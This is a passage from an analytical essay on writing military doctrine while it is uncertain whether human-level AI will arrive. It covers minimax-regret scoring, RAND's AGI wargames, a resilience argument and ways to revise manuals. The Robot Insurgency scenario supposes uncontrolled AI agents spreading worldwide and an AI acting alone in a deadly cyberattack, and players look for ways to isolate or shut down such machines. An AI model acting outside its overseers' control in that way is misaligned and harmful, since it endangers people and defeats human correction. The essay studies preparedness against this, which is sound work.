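If human-level AI doesn't arrive, the best doctrine scores 10 and the one written for human-level AI scores 3, so its regret is 7. The hedged doctrine is never the best, but it is never more than two points behind the best score, so the rule picks it.

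The abrupt arrival hardly affects this choice. It produces the worst results in the table, but the best score there is 2, so no doctrine can have a regret above 2 in that column. Without the column, the three doctrines' largest regrets would still be 4, 7 and 2. A staff using this table would choose the same doctrine whether it thought an abrupt arrival likely or nearly impossible, because none of the three does much good there.

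This result depends on the scores. If someone found a way to fight well after an abrupt arrival, the doctrine for human-level AI might score 9 there instead of 2. The regrets in that column would then be 9 for today's doctrine, 0 for the AI doctrine and 8 for the hedged one. Their largest regrets across all columns would be 9, 7 and 8, so the AI doctrine would be the choice. The choice changes once the AI doctrine's score for an abrupt arrival rises above 8. People who want doctrine for human-level AI now therefore have to show that it would work, not only that the danger is great.

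Another flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the original scores also included a doctrine for forces that hide underground without computers, which scores 0, 0 and 10. Hardly anyone would choose it, since it is useless in two of the three futures. But it raises the best score for an abrupt arrival to 10, which raises the largest regrets of the original three doctrines to 10, 8 and 9. The rule rejects the underground doctrine but switches from the hedged doctrine to the one for human-level AI.

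Rough probabilities are a useful check on the answer. If the chance of a gradual arrival is 20 per cent and an abrupt one is impossible, today's doctrine averages 8.8 and the hedged one 7.8, so the hedges aren't worth it. If an abrupt arrival is still impossible, the hedged doctrine has the higher average once the chance of a gradual arrival passes 40 per cent. The AI doctrine has the best average only if the chance that human-level AI does not arrive is below about 17 per cent. A staff could reasonably leave a two-year manual unhedged but hedge one that it expects to use for ten years.

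Water agencies in the American West have used robust decision making with river models that hydrologists have tested for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of combat involving human-level AI, so the method is useful for doctrine mainly because it makes people write down which scores they disagree about.

### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND has tried to learn about these futures by putting officials in an imaginary crisis. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that the organisation's centre for the geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. These simulations belong to the same programme of work as Mitre's five national security problems. Girven, a RAND researcher, says their purpose is preparedness, not prediction.

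*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like the present apart from the crisis. It has two turns, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second. Notetakers record what the players want to know and what they wish the government already had.

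RAND has published reports on several scenarios. One of them, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a race between China and an American company.

| Scenario | Runs | First turn | Second turn | What players' advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles | Officials blame uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading worldwide | Who was responsible |
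| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company claims to have AGI and wants government support | What AGI meant and whether being first gave a lasting advantage |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on another scenario, lists biological surveillance and early warning among the proposed capabilities.

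The most useful finding from Robot Insurgency is that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, players wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a coalition that included China. If an AI was acting alone, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly threaten China and ask for its cooperation at the same time, so players in every run wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

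They also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would help no matter who was responsible. These included better defending military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and drones. They wanted backup systems and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. Some asked for rules of engagement for new kinds of threat, which is the closest the exercise came to military doctrine. In two runs the players discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy robots themselves, but could not agree.

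In Two Moonshots, players who thought AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedure. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. So a definition that seems academic in peacetime could affect how close two nuclear powers come to war.

These exercises are weak evidence about what would work. The players said what they wanted, but nobody tested whether it would have stopped the AI. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency groups, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. All of them played politicians and senior officials, so the exercises provide little evidence about how a brigade would fight. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. They plan to give future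 players some of the missing capabilities, which would better test how much each one helps.

### Jackson's case for resilience

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, July 2026) repeats several of the wishes from Robot Insurgency as practical advice. Jackson expects disruptive AI accidents to become normal as people connect unpredictable systems to complicated ones. He argues that a country that copes better with these accidents could gain an advantage over one with better AI.

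He compares the competition to a sprint followed by a marathon. The sprint is the race to build advanced AI. During the marathon, countries accumulate its benefits, minus the damage it causes. In his illustration, the runner-up in the sprint eventually overtakes the winner because its costs are 5 per cent lower.

How long the runner-up takes to overtake the winner depends on how much damage AI does. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts three years late but suffers 5% less damage. If the winner suffers damage of 95 a year, it gains a net 5 a year and the runner-up gains 9.75, so the runner-up moves ahead a little over six years after the winner started. If the winner suffers damage of only 20 a year, it gains 80 and the runner-up gains 81, so catching up takes 243 years. Resilience can therefore reverse the result only when AI does almost as much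 harm as good, or more harm than good.

The argument also suits economies better than war. A company that is three years behind can wait for the leader's accidents to add up, but a country at war may not survive that long. Jackson sets aside the most extreme futures and barely discusses military use, so his paper offers little help with an abrupt arrival of human-level AI.

His practical measures are still useful to armed forces. Operators would keep some way to run power, communications and other essential services without AI, even if it were slower and more expensive. They would limit what an AI agent could access and how many actions it could take in an hour. Local authorities would settle in advance who may disconnect a data centre, so that nobody has to negotiate while the damage spreads. Most of these steps work even when nobody knows who caused the trouble, which is the problem that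 paralysed the players in Robot Insurgency.

### Costs, late warnings and vague manuals

All these methods take money and time away from preparing for the wars a force already expects. A brigade that spends ten days practising without networks loses ten days of practice with them. Jackson acknowledges that keeping a manual fallback beside an automated system has real costs. A hedge also looks like waste in quiet years, so a budget office can easily cut it.

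Staffs can reduce this problem by preferring hedges that also help against ordinary enemies. Paper loading lists are useful after a storm or a conventional cyberattack, and units that can fight without networks are better prepared for Russian jamming. Such hedges also ease Hopkins's dilemma about relying on networks. A hedge that works only against superintelligence needs a much better justification.

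Signposts may also appear too late. Suppose one appears 18 months before human-level AI changes combat. If officials take four months to agree that it has appeared, a full revision takes ten months and retraining takes a year, units would be ready eight months late. If a draft had already been agreed, the 100-day procedure for smaller changes might be enough, and units that had practised parts of the draft might retrain in six months. They would then be ready about five months early. Preparing a draft in advance can therefore matter more than finding an earlier signpost. Even a draft wouldn't be enough if AI improved so fast that the signpost appeared only weeks ahead.

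Early signposts bring false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive during a manual's lifetime, and a certain signpost appears in 80 per cent of the cases in which the AI arrives and 10 per cent of those in which it doesn't. When the signpost appears, the chance of arrival is still about 30 per cent. That would justify retraining a few units and finishing the draft, but not getting rid of the tanks.

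A more basic objection is that doctrine full of doubts can't train soldiers. A crew under missile attack needs to know which button to press, and teaching it several alternatives for an unknown future could make it worse at all of them. AUSA's essay argues that lacking a suitable doctrine also weakens generals' advice, because politicians are more likely to respect that advice when an established doctrine supports it. The Army made the opposite error with the Pentomic division, when it reorganised units around a kind of war that nobody had fought.

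These objections justify keeping doubt out of drills, but not out of the whole manual. A crew can learn one firm procedure while its commander knows what would make that procedure dangerous. The commanders Finkel describes similarly had to defend a plan in front of their troops and question it with their staffs.

### Expiry dates, stated assumptions and lasting principles

A doctrine office could put these ideas into practice in several ways without writing a separate manual for human-level AI.

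| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Forces a review even if nobody asks for one | AI may change between reviews |
| Stated assumptions | Helps commanders see which advice has failed | Writers miss what they take for granted |
| Separate principles and procedures | Lets procedures change quickly | Principles can be wrong or too vague to use |

The simplest remedy is to give each manual an expiry date. If the staff reviews a manual every five years and an assumption is equally likely to fail at any time, the average wait between the failure and the next review is two and a half years. Annual reviews would cut that to six months. But a full revision takes 300 days, so a staff that rewrote every manual yearly would do little else. A short annual check of the assumptions the doctrine depends on most would be more practical. The old text should stay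 in force until a replacement is ready, because a unit must keep defending itself after its manual expires.

If manuals stated their assumptions, reviewers could examine them during that annual check. For example, a manual that requires units to confirm surprising orders by voice could add that this assumes no enemy can fake the commander's voice. An officer who learned of a convincing fake would then know which instruction to stop trusting, without waiting for a new edition. Stated assumptions would also help commanders judge when to depart from doctrine. However, many manuals are public, and an enemy could use the list to choose what to attack. The most sensitive assumptions would have to go in a classified supplement, which fewer officers would see.

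Separating principles from procedures has the best historical support. AUSA's essay quotes an Army study of the 1991 Gulf War that praised the 1986 manual for offering a way of thinking about war rather than instructions for using the equipment of the time. Some of the manual's ideas were so far ahead of the Army's capabilities that many officers hesitated to apply them fully, yet the doctrine worked well in Kuwait. The study called the manual's four tenets (initiative, agility, depth and synchronisation) timeless.

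The essay considers that praise too generous. Planners of the 1989 invasion of Panama had to deal with much that the doctrine did not cover, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq raised more such matters. Principles can also depend on assumptions without anyone noticing. Synchronisation means coordinating forces in time and space, so the forces must be able to communicate or have agreed on a plan beforehand. The advice to take the initiative would be dangerous if followed by an AI that had misunderstood its orders. Principles therefore need their assumptions written beside them as much as procedures do, even if principles are likely to last longer.
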